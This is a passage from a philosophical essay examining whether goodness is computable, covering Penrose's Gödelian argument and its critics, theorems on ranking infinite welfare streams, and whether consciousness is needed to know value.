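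The computer scientist Drew McDermott (1995), in *Penrose is Wrong*, doubts that mathematicians are sound at all. In 1879 A. B. Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody published the flaw in it for eleven years. A computer doesn't have to be sound either. McDermott imagines a program that responds to any statement by printing the statement and its denial. It follows its instructions perfectly but contradicts itself every time. So he accepts that mathematicians are not using an algorithm they could know to be sound, but he thinks this is harmless, because a computer could be as good at mathematics as they are and just as fallible.

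The logician Solomon Feferman is a more surprising critic, because he too thought it extremely implausible that the mind is a computer. In *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, he said that Penrose's argument did nothing to strengthen that opinion. He thought mathematicians find proofs through insight and inspiration, not by searching mechanically through every possible proof. But that only describes how they work, and a machine might reach the same theorems in another way. Feferman also reports that Gödel concluded, more cautiously, that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some problems about whole numbers are absolutely unsolvable.

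Penrose's 1994 book *Shadows of the Mind* contains a further argument, which Chalmers takes more seriously. Suppose I am a certain program. I know that my reasoning is sound, so I know that the program is sound, and that it stays sound if we add the true statement that I am that program. I can therefore see that the enlarged program's Gödel statement is true, even though the enlarged program can't prove it. But I am now supposed to be equivalent to the enlarged program, so I can't have been the original one.

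Chalmers blames the assumption that I know I am sound, since it leads to a contradiction even for a mind that isn't a computer. The sentence "I do not believe this sentence" shows how. If I believed it, I would be mistaken. So if I am certain that I never make mistakes, I can conclude that I don't believe it. But that is what the sentence states, so now I do believe it. Penrose (1996) answers that the paradox disappears if we consider only beliefs of the form "this computation never stops." This shows that a mind that isn't a program could safely trust itself on such questions. But someone who thinks we are programs can still say that we aren't entitled to be certain we are sound. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, for example, trusted his basic principles until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them.

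AI systems now prove major theorems, which makes it harder to believe that mathematical insight needs something computers lack. This doesn't settle whether Penrose's argument is correct, because his conclusion is about everything mathematicians could in principle establish, and no finite list of theorems covers that.

### From mathematics to goodness

Even if Penrose is right about mathematics, he needs the further premise that all conscious thinking is, at root, the same phenomenon to reach a conclusion about value. In 1990 he listed "artistic appraisal" and "common sense" among the phrases people use for activities that seem to need consciousness, in contrast to phrases like "following rules mindlessly". He argued that if even mathematical judgement is not algorithmic, something non-algorithmic could matter at least as much in other areas. McDermott objects that this premise treats consciousness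 as a single thing that accounts for insight, awareness and free will, and he asks how it applies to five-year-olds, who are plainly aware but know nothing of Gödel.

Penrose is sympathetic to the idea that goodness is real and independent of us. In the Why Are We Here interview *Truth, Beauty and Goodness*, he says that morality involves something much deeper than whatever makes a society run smoothly, and that it is tied up with consciousness. But he gives no argument like the one from Gödel, and says he doesn't like to talk about these subjects because they are much easier to get wrong than mathematics, where you can see who is right.

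That difference makes it hard to adapt his argument to ethics. In 1990 he argued from mathematicians' agreement that they all use the same algorithm, if they use one at all, and he described such agreement as almost unique to mathematics. People who understand the cases for both the hospital and the forest may still disagree. And no one has shown how to take a program that ranks outcomes and construct a comparison that people can prove it gets wrong.

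### Ranking endless futures

Economists have found a mathematical limit that applies to betterness directly. Suppose humanity never dies out and each generation has a welfare of either 1 or 0. Here are two possible futures:

- *X*: 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …
- *Y*: 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …

We might expect a ranking of such futures to meet two conditions. Under the first, Pareto, a future is better than another if it is at least as good for every generation and better for some. Under the second, finite anonymity, swapping welfare among a finite number of generations makes a future neither better nor worse. Sidgwick thought that when people live makes no difference to the value of their happiness, and the mathematician Frank Ramsey blamed the discounting of later enjoyments on "the weakness of the imagination".

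These conditions don't determine how to rank *X* and *Y*. Each is better for half the generations, and this remains true after any finite number of swaps. Comparing running totals doesn't help much either. The overtaking rule ranks a future higher if its total eventually stays ahead by at least some fixed amount. The totals for *X* are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and so on, and those for *Y* are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and so on. *Y* draws level at every second generation, so the rule ranks neither above the other.

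Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that some complete and transitive ranking of all such futures meets both conditions. But his proof uses the axiom of choice, which states that for any collection of non-empty sets there is a way to pick one member from each, even if nobody can give a rule for picking. *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set* (Lauwers, 2009) shows that any such proof needs an assumption of this kind.

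His proof turns an endless list of dates into a pair of futures. In the first, the generations from the first date up to the second have a welfare of 1, as do those from the third up to the fourth, and so on. In the second, the generations in the remaining gaps between dates have a welfare of 1. The list 1, 2, 3, 4, … gives *X* and then *Y*. Suppose a complete ranking puts *X* below *Y*. Crossing out the first date leaves the list 2, 3, 4, …, which gives *Y* and then *X* with the first generation's welfare removed. That altered future is no better than *X*, so it ranks below *Y*, and the first future of the pair is now the better one instead of the worse.

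The same thing happens with any list whose first future is worse. Lauwers shows that if the first future is not worse, crossing out other dates can make it worse. So every endless list contains another endless list with the opposite verdict. Mathematicians call a collection of lists with this property non-Ramsey, and in 1977 Adrian Mathias showed that the usual axioms of set theory, without the axiom of choice, cannot prove that one exists. Lauwers concludes that a ranking that meets the two conditions is either incomplete or has no explicit description. The mathematician Hermann Weyl compared proofs of the kind Svensson gives to announcing that a treasure exists without disclosing its location, and Lauwers adds that nobody will ever disclose the location of this one.

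The economist William Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, reached a similar result by a different method, for futures in which welfare can take any value from 0 to 1. He used a weaker Pareto condition that applies only when every generation is better off. Zame showed that even if someone wrote down a formula that defines a ranking, they could never prove from the standard axioms, even with the axiom of choice, that the ranking was complete and transitive and met the conditions.

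Some of these rankings put one future strictly above the other in almost every pair, as Greinecker and Nielsen prove in a correction to Zame's paper, also titled *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*. Zame had argued that any such ranking would treat almost all pairs as ties, which would have made it nearly useless even if someone could describe it. He had shown that two sets of pairs each contain no part with a positive size, and he inferred the same of the two sets combined. That doesn't follow if the sets are so irregular that they have no definite size. His other results stand, because their proofs use this step only for sets with a definite size.

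Whether anyone can explicitly describe a ranking depends on the conditions it must meet and on how finely welfare is divided. Hammond equity is the condition that narrowing the gap between a better-off and a worse-off generation is an improvement, even if the better-off one loses more than the other gains. According to *On construction of social welfare orders satisfying Hammond equity and Weak Pareto* (2016), a ranking that meets this condition and Zame's Pareto condition can be constructed explicitly exactly when every set of possible welfare levels has a lowest member. This holds if the levels are the whole numbers from 0 upwards, but not if they are the fractions between 0 and 1.

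Whether a ranking has a utility function is a separate question from whether anyone can construct it. *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* (2020) proves that rankings satisfying anonymity and another version of Pareto have neither a utility function nor an explicit description. But Ram Sewak Dubey and Tapan Mitra give an example of a ranking that has a utility function but that nobody can construct. So a proof that numbers can represent betterness would not guarantee that anyone could say what the numbers were.

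### Would a special faculty help?

A ranking that nobody can construct is further out of reach than one that is merely not computable. For example, we can describe the halting problem in a sentence, though no program solves it. The difference matters even for futures that a program can produce one generation at a time. We can list these programs in order and start with the pairs of futures that Pareto and anonymity already rank. Then we take the remaining pairs one by one, favouring the future whose program comes first in the list unless the rankings so far already settle the pair. This describes a complete but arbitrary ranking.

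But no algorithm could apply it. Suppose every generation in one future has a welfare of 0, while in another, generation n has a welfare of 1 if a certain program stops at step n, and 0 otherwise. The second future is better if the program ever stops, and otherwise the two are the same. An algorithm that could make every comparison of this kind would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

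Even perfect insight into value would not help here. Everyone agrees that one happy generation is better than none, but no algorithm can work out whether that generation will ever arrive.

Rational intuition soon runs into difficulty, though a believer in it might still claim to see how all the other futures compare. *X* and *Y* may seem equally good, since *Y* is *X* with everyone's welfare delayed by one generation and a 0 added at the start. If that delay makes no difference, then delaying *Y* in the same way makes no difference either, so the resulting future, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …, must be as good as *X*. But it differs from *X* only in that the first generation is worse off, so by Pareto it is worse.

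It is simpler to conclude that the ranking has gaps. Overtaking is easy to state, treats generations impartially, and leaves *X* and *Y* unranked. But if Dorr and colleagues are right that "better" never leaves gaps, we must either accept facts about which endless future is better that no formula provably captures, or give up one of the conditions. None of this matters for the valley if the county's decision affects only a finite number of people.

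### Can only a conscious being know what is good?

Perhaps a computer would miss the good for a different reason, which is that it feels nothing. Yudkowsky quotes someone he describes only as a famous early transhumanist, whose view is one that the British philosopher David Pearce has long defended. On this view, the badness of agony is part of the experience itself, and "only a zombie wouldn't value Heaven over Hell". A zombie, in this sense, is a being that behaves like a person but has no experiences. The argument can be put like this:

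1. Only a being that has felt something like agony can know that agony is bad.
2. Running a program does not, by itself, make anything feel.
3. So nothing can know that agony is bad just by running a program.

The first premise is most plausible for pain, but even there it seems too strong. A surgeon who has never had a kidney stone doesn't know what one feels like, but she knows from her patients that kidney stones are terrible, and much worse than a grazed knee. She may have borrowed this knowledge from people who have felt the pain, but a machine could borrow it in the same way.

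Feeling helps even less with comparisons. Nobody experiences two patients' pains side by side, so anyone who judges which is worse must do it some other way. And if a forest that nobody visits has value, that value isn't part of any experience.

Philosophers disagree about the second premise. John Searle imagined sitting in a locked room and answering questions in Chinese by following a program's rules by hand. He would understand no Chinese, so he concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Penrose finds this argument persuasive for simple programs but not conclusive for the far more complicated ones that consciousness might require.

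Penrose thinks the physical processes behind consciousness can't even be simulated by a computer. Apart from the argument from Gödel's theorem, his case rests on a guess about physics. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggest that consciousness depends on quantum effects in microtubules, tiny tubes inside nerve cells. Nautilus' *Roger Penrose On Why Consciousness Does Not Compute* (2017) reports the physicist Max Tegmark's calculation that such effects would break down within 100 quadrillionths of a second, far too quickly to play a part in thought. It also reports that scientists in Japan detected vibrations in microtubules in 2013, which Penrose and Hameroff took as a sign that the brain is not too warm for quantum effects. Chalmers points out that even if the effects exist, it is no easier to see why they should produce feelings than why computation should.

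Searle thought a computer could in principle simulate everything a brain does and still feel nothing. If he is right, the second premise is true, but a computer could give the same verdicts as the wisest person in the valley, including verdicts about pain, without knowing what the patients' pain was like. The argument would then show that the computer lacked one way of knowing about value, but not that any fact about what is better was beyond computation.
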